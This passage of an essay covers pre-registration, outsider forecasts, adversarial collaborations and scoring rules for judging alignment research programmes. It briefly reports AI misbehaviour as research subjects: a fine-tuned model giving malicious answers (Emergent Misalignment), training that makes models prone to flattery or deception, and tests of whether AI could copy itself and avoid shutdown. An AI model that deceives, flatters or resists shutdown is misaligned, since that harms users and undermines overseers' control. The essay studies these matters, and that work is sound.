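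The researcher then added an auxiliary assumption that transformers also copy some early inputs forward, whether or not they need them. On 31 May the researcher registered two predictions that followed from the revised hypothesis, both about records of visits to a website. The first was that the network would keep the size of the first request in a visit, because that is an early input. The second was that it would not keep a running count of large responses, because it would have to compute the count and didn't need it. The first prediction succeeded, with a gap of 0.168. The second failed, with a gap of 0.29, or 0.22 after the researcher allowed for the count's tendency to rise during a visit.

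The researcher dropped the broader hypothesis and kept only the claim about copying. The post lists two successes out of two for that claim, but the researcher got the idea for it from the maze result, so only the website result is a successful prediction. Even that prediction may not have been novel. The researcher gave about a 40 per cent chance to the criticism that the claim merely restates what people already know about transformers, and nobody had asked other researchers for their forecasts beforehand.

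Readers also have to trust the dates to some extent, because a researcher could quickly train a small network first and then backdate the predictions in Git. But someone doing that would be unlikely to include two predictions that failed. Because the thresholds were already public, the researcher couldn't reinterpret the maze result as a success, and readers can see exactly how the hypothesis was narrowed.

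### Predictions that nobody tests

All of these methods hold researchers to a plan for a single study. Researchers in a programme make predictions for years, and they can make their record look better by choosing which ones to test. Suppose they register 20 predictions, and early work suggests that eight will fail. They test only the other 12, and nine succeed. They can truthfully report a success rate of 75 per cent, and every paper may match its registration. If they had tested all 20 and the eight had failed as expected, the rate would have been 45 per cent.

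Shard theory's CoinRun prediction, for example, was left open because the team moved on to other games before reporting an answer. The team may have had good reasons, but a reader of only its finished studies would not learn about this prediction.

A register for a whole programme should list every prediction, with the claim it tests and a deadline. At the deadline, someone outside the programme should mark the prediction as confirmed, failed, cancelled or untested, and give the reason. An untested prediction should not count as a failure, because the money may have run out or the necessary model may never have become available. But a funder should worry if researchers keep testing a programme's auxiliary assumptions and never test its hard core. For predictions that would be dangerous to publish, the register could show only a hash, the deadline and the outcome, as long as a trusted outsider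 has read the full text.

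## Asking outsiders to forecast, to measure surprise

A register shows what a programme's members predicted and when, but not whether anyone else would have predicted the same thing. To find out, someone has to collect probabilities from outsiders before the result is known. These probabilities form a baseline forecast, which is used as the denominator of the likelihood ratio.

### Collecting a baseline

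A funder should ask for forecasts from members of rival programmes, researchers in neighbouring fields and generalists with good forecasting records. It should keep each group's forecasts separate, because a rival's forecast shows what a competing theory implies, while a generalist's mostly shows what past trends suggest.

The best time to ask outsiders for a forecast is after the programme has registered the exact wording of its question and before anyone runs the experiment. They should all get the resolution criteria and the results of similar earlier experiments. They shouldn't see the programme's own probability at first, because people tend to drift towards a number they have seen. The question itself can also be a hint, since people may suspect there is a reason for asking about a strange outcome, so it helps to hide it among other plausible outcomes. After answering, they can read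 the programme's reasoning and answer again. The first answer measures surprise, and the change shows how far the reasoning persuaded them.

The format of the survey seems to matter less. DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020), in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, collected forecasts for three registered reports in development economics and randomly varied the format of the questions. It made little difference whether people typed a number or moved a slider, or which units they used. But a slider with a wider range produced higher forecasts, so everyone should get the same range.

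Combining the answers is hard when there are only a few, because the mean and median can differ widely. Three readers of Turner's maze questionnaire gave 15, 20 and 60 per cent to the claim that the network had several goals. Their mean is about 32 per cent and their median is 20. If Turner's team had forecast 80 per cent, a YES would have had a likelihood ratio of 2.5 against the mean and 4 against the median. The median is usually safer in a small group because one extreme answer can't move it far, but it matters more to choose the rule in advance and publish every answer.

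Outsiders may also partly believe the programme. Suppose they think its hard core has a 40 per cent chance of being right, and give the outcome a probability of 0.8 if it is right and 0.2 if it is wrong. Their forecast is then 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. The programme's 0.8 is only 1.8 times this forecast, although the outsiders think the outcome is four times as likely if the hard core is right as if it is wrong. Whoever runs the survey should therefore also ask how likely the outcome would be if the hard core were false. Nobody can score that answer directly, but it is closer to what a funder needs to know.

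### How well people forecast experiments

A baseline is useful only if the people who supply it know something, and the best evidence that they do comes from social science. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, studied an experiment in which online workers pressed two keys in turn for ten minutes, with different payments or other encouragement. They told 208 academic experts the results of three treatments and asked them to forecast another 15. The experts' average forecasts had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual results.

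The average was more accurate than 96 per cent of the individual forecasts. Averaging helps because people's separate errors partly cancel. If ten people each make independent errors of about 10 points, their average will typically be off by about 3 (10 / √10). But if all ten also guess 5 points too high for the same reason, adding more people who share that bias won't reduce it.

Academic rank, citations and field did not correlate with accuracy. Experts' forecasts were closer to the actual results than non-experts' forecasts, but experts were no better at ranking the treatments. DellaVigna and Pope used signs such as effort and accuracy on other treatments to pick out a group of non-experts who then beat the experts.

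Researchers can now collect such forecasts routinely on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where they post a study and other people predict its results. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed all 100 projects posted from 2020 to 2024, which drew 53,298 forecasts. For the 66 projects with results, the average forecast was again a good guide to which effects would be large, but forecasters overestimated the effects. Academics did slightly better than other people, though expertise in the study's field did not help.

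Forecasters on the platform who were more confident were less accurate, although confidence had weakly predicted accuracy in the key-pressing study. It therefore seems unwise to give confident forecasters more weight. Past accuracy is a better basis for weighting forecasts, since DellaVigna and Vivalt found that the same people tended to do well across studies.

The overestimation can produce false surprises. If outsiders tend to expect treatments to work, a programme can look insightful just by predicting that most of them won't. A funder with enough past forecasts could estimate the usual overestimate and subtract it before making the comparison.

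Prediction markets on replications test a simpler kind of forecast: whether a published finding will hold up when other researchers repeat the experiment. In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (2015), Anna Dreber and colleagues had researchers trade on psychology findings. For the 41 completed replications, the final prices correctly predicted the outcome 71 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for a survey of the traders beforehand. The markets' accuracy is less impressive given that only 16 of the findings replicated, so someone who bet on failure every time would have been right 61 per cent of the time.

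The markets did better in a 2018 project by Colin Camerer and colleagues, *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*. The average price implied that 63 per cent of the 21 findings would replicate, and 62 per cent did. The correlation between prices and outcomes was 0.84. But traders in both projects could read the original paper, including its sample size and the strength of its result. Outsiders forecasting a new experiment on an AI model have much less information.

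All of this evidence is about single results. Nobody in these studies had to forecast whether a line of research would still be producing confirmed new predictions in ten years. The studies support asking outsiders how surprising a particular prediction is, but give no reason to trust their verdict on a whole research programme.

### The emergent misalignment survey

Alignment researchers have at least one well-known baseline of this sort. *Emergent Misalignment* (Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues, 2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the model did not mention to the user. The trained model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as naming leading Nazis as ideal dinner guests. It gave malicious answers about 6 per cent of the time on a preregistered set of questions and 20 per cent of the time on a set chosen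 to show the effect (Filan, 2025, interview with Evans). The original model almost never gave such answers.

Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers who didn't know the results, according to Evans, whom Zvi quotes in *On Emergent Misalignment*. Respondents read a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed with other plausible ones, and judged how surprising each would be. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

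The survey proved useful within days. When people on Twitter said the result was obvious, Evans could point out that researchers had not expected it. One critic softened his position slightly, saying he disagreed with those researchers.

Measuring how far expectations missed is harder. Evans, who called the exercise "a little survey" in an interview with 80,000 Hours, reported the outcome in words. Ratings of surprise can't be turned into probabilities, because "highly surprising" might mean 1 per cent to one person and 15 per cent to another. If a theory had given the result a probability of 0.6, the likelihood ratio would be 60 in the first case and 4 in the second. The team could instead have asked for the probability that at least 5 per cent of the model's answers to a fixed set of questions would be malicious.

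No research programme earned credit from the surprise, because none had predicted the result. The team found it by accident while testing whether models can describe their own behaviour. One commentator, Colin Fraser, claimed to have predicted it. According to Zvi, Fraser had said that changing some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways. Zvi judged this correct but too general to deserve much credit, which seems right, since almost any odd behaviour would have confirmed it.

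Researchers are also more likely to run and publicise such a survey when they already think their result is strange. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) describes the field as repeatedly surprised by how trained models behave in new situations. That may well be true, but measuring how often experts are surprised would require surveying them before ordinary experiments too.

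### An expert panel that expected slower progress

The Forecasting Research Institute has run a much larger and more regular survey since 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its members include AI scientists, economists and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score any AI model would reach on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that an OpenAI model reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed.

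A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. The new model had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved only one, but together they had solved three different problems. The forecast was still badly wrong about the score, but the jump in ability may have been smaller than it looks.

The same bias appeared in a tournament that the institute ran in 2022 with 169 people. It asked about AI systems' scores on three tests, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts had given the actual results probabilities of 21.4, 25 and 43.5 per cent, while superforecasters had given them 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 per cent. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions settled by mid-2025, so their overall records would not have shown which group to trust on AI.

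How much credit a programme gets depends heavily on which group it is compared with. If the programme's members had given the MMLU result a probability of 0.8, the ratio would be 3.2 against the experts and about 11 against the superforecasters. To avoid rewarding a programme merely for expecting fast progress, a funder can add a forecast that just extends the recent trend. If the trend forecast does as well as the programme's, the programme's theory deserves little of the credit.

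Forecasts about AI are not always too low. Those registered on the blog Planned Obsolescence in December 2024 for the end of 2025 were somewhat too high for test scores and much too low for AI companies' revenue. A funder therefore can't correct for underestimation by raising every forecast about AI.

The panel's medians also hide a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to differences between people and half to each person's own uncertainty. If half the experts say 0.1 and half say 0.7, a prediction of 0.7 would surprise the first group but not the second.

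The panel also shows how easily a badly worded question can spoil a baseline. One question asked what share of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of events. The Forecasting Research Institute at first presented the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios, but someone who is certain that 30 per cent of panellists will choose "rapid" has not given rapid progress a 30 per cent chance. After readers objected, the institute revised both its report and the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

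### AI systems as forecasters

Most alignment agendas will never have a panel of this size, so a cheap AI forecast is an attractive substitute. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander paid $8 for a five-minute AI forecast of whether the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. The system estimated the probability at 7 per cent, a rival system at 8.8 per cent and a human superforecaster at 5 to 10 per cent. It is reassuring that the forecasts are consistent, but all three could be wrong.

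Predicting research results is a different skill. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave language models descriptions of pairs of research ideas and asked which idea in each pair would do better on a set of standard tests. Leading models did no better than chance. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and able to search older papers chose correctly in 77 per cent of 1,585 new pairs.

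Twenty-five human experts also judged 45 of the pairs, with five experts voting on each. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9 per cent), and the system was right on 29 (64.4 per cent). With so few pairs, the size of the system's lead is quite uncertain. The experts also spent only about nine minutes on each pair. Still, it is striking that specialists did no better than chance on topics close to their own work.

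The main danger in such tests is leakage, where a model recalls the answer from its training data instead of forecasting it. To guard against this, Wen and colleagues used pairs in which at least one idea had appeared after GPT-4.1's training data ended, and blocked searches for papers published after that date. They also tested the system on unpublished projects, where its accuracy was 63.6 per cent. That is a better guide than 77 per cent to how it would do on an agenda's new predictions, although the accuracy may be lower only because the unpublished projects were harder to predict.

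Leakage is a reason to distrust many claims about AI forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) notes that most claims that AI matches the best human forecasters came from tests on questions that already had answers, and that live tests had not reliably reproduced those results. As of May 2026, professional forecasters were still ahead of individual AI systems on live questions, though specialised systems have improved since then. A register of predictions avoids leakage because the AI system has to answer before the result exists. But a funder can't use a 2026 model to work out how surprising a 2023 result was at the time.

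*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) reports tests of language models' predictions on more than 2,600 records of AI experiments. Giving the models lessons from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the rank correlation between their predictions and the actual results by 0.27. This could improve the ranking more than switching models or letting the model reason for longer.

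The most relevant test for alignment is *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which asked forecasters whether training a given model on a given set of data would make it noticeably more prone to a fault such as flattery or deception. The researchers in Evans's survey had got this kind of question wrong. A forecaster's score was how often it gave a higher probability to a case where the fault appeared than to one where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. Leading models that read only the question and a sample of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

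Chen and colleagues then built a system that scored 0.801. An AI model reads the training data and rates how strongly and how broadly it encourages bad behaviour. A simple formula combines these ratings with how often each fault appeared in earlier training runs and how prone the new model already is to that fault. The system's average squared error was 0.134. The fault appeared in about 22 per cent of cases, and predicting 22 per cent every time would have given an error of about 0.17, so the system did moderately better than that. The researchers measured the faults with multiple-choice questions, which may not match how a model behaves in conversation.

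The system's dependence on earlier results is an advantage when it serves as a baseline, because an alignment agenda that can't beat a formula fitted to last year's experiments has probably not predicted anything new. But fitting the formula requires many similar experiments, and an agenda's most important predictions may have no precedent. Alexander faced a version of this problem when two AI forecasters put the chance of a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI at 1 and 2.2 per cent. He decided not to defer to them, because the question was so unlike the ones they had been tested on.

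### When outsiders know too little or too much

Small fields may not have enough qualified outsiders. Even on the prominent question of how far AI could speed up AI research, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey of only eight experts and ten superforecasters. Most people who could follow infrabayesianism's mathematics well enough to make a forecast probably work on it already.

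In a small field, researchers can also hear about a result before it is published. Those who have will give it a high probability, and the prediction will look less surprising than it was. The survey should ask people what they have heard and exclude anyone who knows the outcome. Wen and colleagues did something similar when they discarded three answers from experts who had already read about both ideas. Closing the survey before the experiment starts is even safer.

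Outsiders' ignorance causes the opposite error. Suppose outsiders know nothing about a new type of network and answer 50 per cent to every question about it. The team that built it gives 90 per cent to three outcomes, and all three happen. If the questions are independent, the combined ratio is (0.9 / 0.5)³, or about 5.8, but the team may have needed only a few weeks of experience with the network, and no theory, to predict this well. The outsiders' 50 per cent didn't come from a rival view, so the team's success doesn't refute anything they believed.

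A funder can reduce this error by including people who know the experimental system well but reject the programme's hard core, and by asking them to explain their forecasts in a sentence. The explanation helps distinguish a rival prediction that can fail, such as "I expect 20 per cent because networks keep only what they need", from a guess such as "I have no idea, so 50 per cent". The ratio against these specialists measures the hard core's contribution more fairly than the ratio against general outsiders. The funder should name the specialists beforehand, because in any large group somebody will guess right by luck.

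## Getting rival programmes to agree on tests in advance

A forecast from a programme's rivals shows what they expected, but it doesn't commit anyone to accepting the result. After a failure the programme's members can still call the experiment a poor test, and after a success its rivals can do the same. In an adversarial collaboration, rival camps design a study together and fix each side's predictions beforehand, so they have to raise such objections before they know the result. The method usually goes like this:

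1. Each camp writes down what its theory implies, and the two look for outcomes on which they differ.
2. They choose an experiment and agree which results would count for or against each theory, and how heavily.
3. They register the predictions, the analysis and the agreed meaning of each outcome.
4. Researchers with no stake in either theory collect and analyse the data.
5. The neutral team reports how each prediction did, and each camp publishes its own reading.

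Researchers who preregister alone never have to get a critic to agree on what a failure would mean.

### Two theories of consciousness

The closest thing to a full trial of this method on whole research programmes is in neuroscience. Lucia Melloni and like-minded scientists began planning it in 2018 (Zimmer 2025, *New York Times*). Their group, the Cogitate Consortium, chose two well-known theories of consciousness and recruited the leading supporters of each.

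Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) holds that consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself. A quantity called phi is roughly how much of this influence belongs to the network as a whole and not to its separate parts. IIT's supporters think the network with the most phi probably lies towards the back of the brain's cortex. Stanislas Dehaene's global neuronal workspace theory (workspace theory) holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, above all through the prefrontal cortex at the front. The broadcast begins with a sudden burst of activity called ignition.

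Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (2023), a few months before the first results became public. The full results are in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025). Of the 256 participants, 120 had fMRI scans, which show where the brain is active by tracking blood flow. Another 102 had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields and is better at showing when activity happens than where. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. The leaders of both camps had agreed beforehand that combining these methods would give the most conclusive test.

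Participants viewed faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each clearly visible for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and looked out for two targets. In every block, half of the pictures came from categories that were irrelevant to the task, so the team could separate the effects of seeing a picture from those of acting on it. Neither camp collected or analysed the data. For fMRI and MEG, the neutral researchers tuned their methods on about a third of the usable data, added the final methods to the preregistration, and applied them to the data from the remaining 73 people for fMRI and 65 for MEG.

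| Question | IIT's supporters predicted | Workspace theory's supporters predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | Best at the back of the cortex, with nothing gained by adding the prefrontal cortex | In the prefrontal cortex too, for both the category of a picture and its orientation | As IIT's supporters predicted. The prefrontal cortex revealed category but hardly any orientation |
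| What happens while a picture stays in view? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | The prefrontal cortex ignites when the picture appears and again when it disappears | IIT passed. Workspace theory failed, because the second ignition was missing |
| Which areas synchronise? | Visual areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | Visual areas and the prefrontal cortex, briefly | Both failed on the registered measure |

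A program using data from the electrodes could distinguish faces from objects with over 95 per cent accuracy at the back of the cortex and about 70 per cent in the prefrontal cortex, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It could also identify which way a face was pointing, but only from activity at the back. The one exception was a score of 35 per cent from prefrontal MEG data, compared with 33 per cent for guessing, and that signal may have leaked from elsewhere.

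The worst result for workspace theory was the absence of the second ignition it had predicted. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted pattern of one burst at the start and another at the end. Ten electrodes in visual areas did show it, so the method could detect the pattern. IIT passed the same test, but on rather weak evidence. Only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain tracked how long a picture lasted, and information about a face's orientation faded after half a second, although the face was still in view.

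The most direct challenge to IIT was the lack of lasting synchrony at the back of the brain. The team found only brief synchrony there, at lower frequencies than IIT's supporters had predicted. With the registered measure, the team also failed to find the link to the prefrontal cortex that workspace theory required. It did find the link in the electrode data with another measure, and rightly labelled that result exploratory.

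### How the two camps answered

IIT's supporters concluded that the results support their claim that the rear of the cortex is sufficient for consciousness. They suggested that the synchrony might occur at other frequencies. They also suggested that the study may have missed it because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They complained, too, that the team had included electrodes that the registered plan would have excluded.

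The point about coverage is fair, and Ferrante and colleagues accept it as a possible explanation. The claim about sufficiency goes too far, because a brain area can carry information about a picture for as long as the picture is in view without being enough on its own to make anyone conscious of it.

Workspace theory's supporters replied in *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*. They stressed that ignition had occurred at the predicted time when pictures appeared, even when the pictures were irrelevant to the task. They also pointed out that the theory's most central predictions concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing, which the study could not test because it used only clearly visible pictures.

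This is true, but Dehaene already knew it when he agreed to the design. The consortium had chosen clearly visible pictures so that nobody could blame a failure on weak signals. The successful prediction is also weak evidence for workspace theory over IIT, because IIT's supporters can accept that the prefrontal cortex responds to a new picture as long as that response isn't necessary for seeing it. In his Collège de France lecture *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, Dehaene (2026) still lists ignition as a key prediction of workspace theory.

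The study doesn't seem to have changed either theory's standing much. Ferrante and colleagues declined to give a verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. ICREA's *Moving consciousness science forward* describes a 2025 letter in *Nature Neuroscience* in which some of IIT's critics argued that the theory isn't testable at all. Their objection is to its hard core, so no pattern of electrode readings would resolve it.

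In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch, later a supporter of IIT, bet the philosopher David Chalmers that researchers would find the brain's signature of consciousness within 25 years. Koch conceded in 2023, and Nautilus' *Inside the big bet on consciousness* describes the Cogitate results as supporting that concession. The study therefore helped to show that the question was still open, but a funder choosing between the two programmes would want more than that.

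Other adversarial collaborations have had similarly mixed effects on opinion. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey that asked scholars whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34 per cent described some change, 24 per cent described none, and 41 per cent gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated, such as that each theory had evolved a bit.

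### Why both hard cores survived

Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that they could not easily test either theory's mathematical or computational core. Nobody can calculate phi for a whole human brain, for example. They instead tested each camp's claims about which brain areas are responsible for consciousness, which belong to the protective belt. They warned that theorists could respond to bad results by revising those claims and keeping the core.

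*The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from another adversarial collaboration on consciousness, explains how the need for a shared test makes this problem worse. Every camp has to predict something about every experiment, but an experiment that tests one theory directly may have little to do with another. Supporters of the second theory then need auxiliary assumptions to produce a prediction, and they have little confidence in it. The camps may also compromise on a question that is peripheral for all of them.

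Suppose sustained synchrony has a probability of 0.6 if IIT's hard core is right and 0.3 if it is wrong. The first figure is no higher because IIT's supporters might be wrong about the frequency, or the electrodes might miss the synchrony. The failure to find sustained synchrony then has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57. Someone who had given IIT a 20 per cent chance of being right should lower it to 12.5 per cent, which is a real drop but hardly a reason to abandon the programme. The consortium agreed on pass-or-fail rules and on how to weight the predictions, but it did not attach such probabilities to them, so readers have to supply their own. Ferrante and colleagues call for a formal way of combining the evidence.

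The philosopher Niccolò Negro (2023), in *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions*, which a journal published the following year, proposes using Lakatos's ideas for this purpose. He wants anyone who appraises a theory to ask three things about each result:

- whether its supporters predicted the result or accommodated it afterwards
- how closely the prediction is tied to the central claims of the theory
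- how bold the prediction was

He adds that one should look at how the research programme develops over time, since a single experiment can't show whether its supporters are repairing it well or badly.

These criteria help interpret the Cogitate results. Both camps made real predictions, so neither has an advantage on the first criterion. IIT's successes look less impressive when judged on boldness because, as Ferrante and colleagues note, supporters of many other theories also expect the back of the cortex to carry the content of visual experience, and some expect the activity there to last. The prediction about synchrony was more distinctive of IIT, and it failed. Workspace theory's prediction of a second ignition was also bold, and its supporters would have deserved a good deal of credit if the ignition had occurred. On this reading, both programmes did worse than the number of passed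 tests suggests, and IIT's lead is small.

The consortium also claimed to follow Lakatos, but it emphasised that failed predictions are more informative than confirmed ones. Lakatos cared mainly about new predictions that succeed. By his standard, the most important fact about the study is that neither camp had a clear success that its rivals hadn't expected.

Negro's criteria still leave a lot to judgement, because he gives no formula for boldness or for closeness to the core. Rivals could reduce disagreement by rating each prediction on both before the experiment. They would also need patience, since the Cogitate study took seven years from first plans to publication, and the testing continues. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out experiments on the same two theories in monkeys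 and mice.

### A bet on the mathematical olympiad

In November 2021, two alignment researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, tried an approach that needed far fewer resources. They had long disagreed about how AI would transform the world. Christiano expected fairly continuous progress, with large economic effects before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky thought there might be a sudden jump with little warning. In a long online exchange, they looked for a bet that would separate their views, but it was surprisingly hard to find one. Yudkowsky's main claim was about the last stage, and it implied little about how the years before should differ from what Christiano expected.

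Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which school students attempt six very hard problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level by the 2025 contest, and a 4 per cent chance that one would solve the hardest problem in any contest from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16 per cent or more.

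Even this simple question caused some confusion. Yudkowsky had said the ability would exist by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI built before that summer's contest. He later had to explain the difference to people trading on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet.

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* quotes the company's account of the conditions: two sessions of four and a half hours, no tools or internet, and proofs written in ordinary language. Google DeepMind reported the same score for one of its models, whose answers the contest's officials marked. Both models solved five of the six problems and failed on the last.

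Yudkowsky won, but neither man had thought the outcome likely. The likelihood ratio in his favour is 0.16 / 0.08, or 2, and somewhat more if his real probability was above 16 per cent. Someone who had thought the two equally good guides to the future should now give Yudkowsky's view a probability of about two-thirds. If no AI had won gold, the ratio in Christiano's favour would have been only 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1. A reader had suggested lowering the required rank until Yudkowsky thought success likely and Christiano still didn't. That would have been a better bet, if they could have found such a rank.

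Christiano wrote down in advance how he would change his mind, which is more useful than what most people do when they bet. He said that an AI winning gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 per cent, which doubles the odds from 1:3 to 2:3. He thought it might also raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30 to 50 per cent.

The outcome supports the first of these changes better than the second. AI improved at mathematics faster than Christiano expected, but someone who expected fast and steady progress would have won the bet as easily as someone who expected a jump. Google DeepMind's systems had come within one point of a gold medal in 2024, so the last step was not large. To test for sudden jumps, Christiano and Yudkowsky would have needed to bet on the size of the largest yearly gain, perhaps across many different tests. The result is not evidence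 for or against Yudkowsky's more important claim, that a very capable AI would probably be impossible to control.

### People who disagree about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the expert panel on AI progress, made a more systematic attempt to find questions that separate two views. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes a project with 22 participants in April and May 2023. The "concerned" group, all experts in the field, gave a median probability of 20 per cent that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 per cent. They discussed their reasons at length, but neither group moved much towards the other.

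The institute then asked which questions with answers by 2030 would most narrow the gap between the groups. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The participants' forecasts implied that the answer would narrow the gap by only about 5 per cent, or roughly 1 percentage point out of 20. Questions about AI's near-term economic effects and most questions about its abilities would narrow it even less.

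Even an important finding can change people's views on catastrophe very little. Suppose a concerned participant expects the finding with a probability of 0.8, and would move their probability of catastrophe from 20 per cent to 21 after a YES and to 16 after a NO. A sceptic expects the finding with a probability of 0.2, and would move from 0.12 per cent to 0.4 after a YES and to 0.05 after a NO. Each person's changes are consistent with their present view (0.8 × 21 + 0.2 × 16 = 20, and 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.12). They disagree sharply about what METR will find, and the result will show which of them made the better forecast, but their probabilities of catastrophe will still be about 16 points or more apart.

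The concerned participants cared most about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics wanted to see real demonstrations of harmful behaviour. A study that settled one group's main question might therefore not change the other group's views.

The groups were much closer on a question that covered a longer period and a broader range of outcomes. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group a 40 per cent chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) picks this out as one of the most thought-provoking results. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how fast and how extreme the changes will be over several decades, and evidence from the next few years has little bearing on that.

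The exact figures shouldn't carry much weight, because there were only 22 people and the institute had picked them because they disagreed. It is also hard to say how a particular finding would change a probability as small as 0.12 per cent. But the result fits what happened to Christiano and Yudkowsky. People who disagree enormously about the long run can hardly disagree at all about the next two years, or can disagree about those years in ways that don't bear on the long run.

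Alignment agendas often differ in this way, so a funder should check for it before paying for a joint study. For each candidate question, both camps can state how likely the outcome is if the first agenda's hard core is right, and how likely if the second's is. If they say 0.7 and 0.6, each success favours the first agenda by a ratio of less than 1.2, and it would take about 18 independent successes to raise someone's confidence in it from 20 to 80 per cent. With 0.8 and 0.2, it would take two. If the camps can't find a question with estimates about that far apart and an answer due before the grant ends, the funder will have to choose between the agendas on other grounds.

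## Scoring a programme's record

Once the deadlines on a programme's predictions have passed, someone has to turn the outcomes into a score. A good score should distinguish a forecast of 55 per cent from one of 95 per cent, which simply counting hits does not do. It should also give forecasters no reason to state a probability they don't believe, though some natural formulas do give them a reason.

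A proper scoring rule is a formula under which forecasters expect the best score by stating their real probability. A funder's rule is not proper if the penalty is the distance between the stated probability x and the result (1 if the outcome occurs, 0 if it doesn't). A researcher who thinks an outcome has a probability of 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.7 × (1 − x) + 0.3 × x, or 0.7 − 0.4x. This is lowest at x = 1, so the researcher expects the best score by claiming to be certain.

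### The Brier and logarithmic scores

In 1950 the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed squaring the distance instead. A forecast of x then costs (1 − x)² if the outcome occurs and x² if it doesn't. The Brier score is the average cost over all questions, so lower is better. Forecasters whose real probability is p expect a cost of:

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x²
= p(1 − p) + (x − p)²

The first term, p(1 − p), doesn't depend on x. The second is zero if they say x = p and positive otherwise, so they can expect the best score by reporting the probability they actually believe.

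The logarithmic score is also proper. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.22 (−ln 0.8) if the outcome occurs and 1.61 (−ln 0.2) if it doesn't.

The two rules differ most in their penalties for extremely confident forecasts that turn out wrong. If an outcome fails to occur, forecasts of 0.99 and 0.999 receive almost the same Brier penalty (0.980 and 0.998), but their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 6.9. A forecast of 0 for an outcome that then occurs receives an infinite logarithmic penalty.

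The difference between two programmes' total logarithmic scores is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio. If a programme gave 0.8 to three independent outcomes, its rivals gave 0.2, and all three occurred, the programme's total penalty is lower by 3 × (1.61 − 0.22), or about 4.16. This is the natural logarithm of 64, the combined likelihood ratio. A funder who wants to know how far to change their mind should therefore prefer the logarithmic score. But one reckless forecast can ruin a short record, so it makes sense to publish the Brier score too and to allow only forecasts between 1 and 99 per cent.

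Both scores reward calibration and the ability to tell cases apart, which even a well-calibrated forecaster may lack. In the table, three forecasters answer the same ten questions, which are split into two groups of five.

| Forecaster | Group in which four outcomes occurred | Group in which one occurred | Well calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| B | 80% | 20% | Yes | 0.16 |
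| C | 60% | 40% | No | 0.20 |

C tells the groups apart as well as B does but is too cautious. Once C has a long enough record, a funder can correct this by reading 60 per cent as 80. No such correction would make A's forecasts useful. For judging a research programme, telling cases apart matters more than calibration, because it is the skill a good theory should provide.

### Subtracting the baseline

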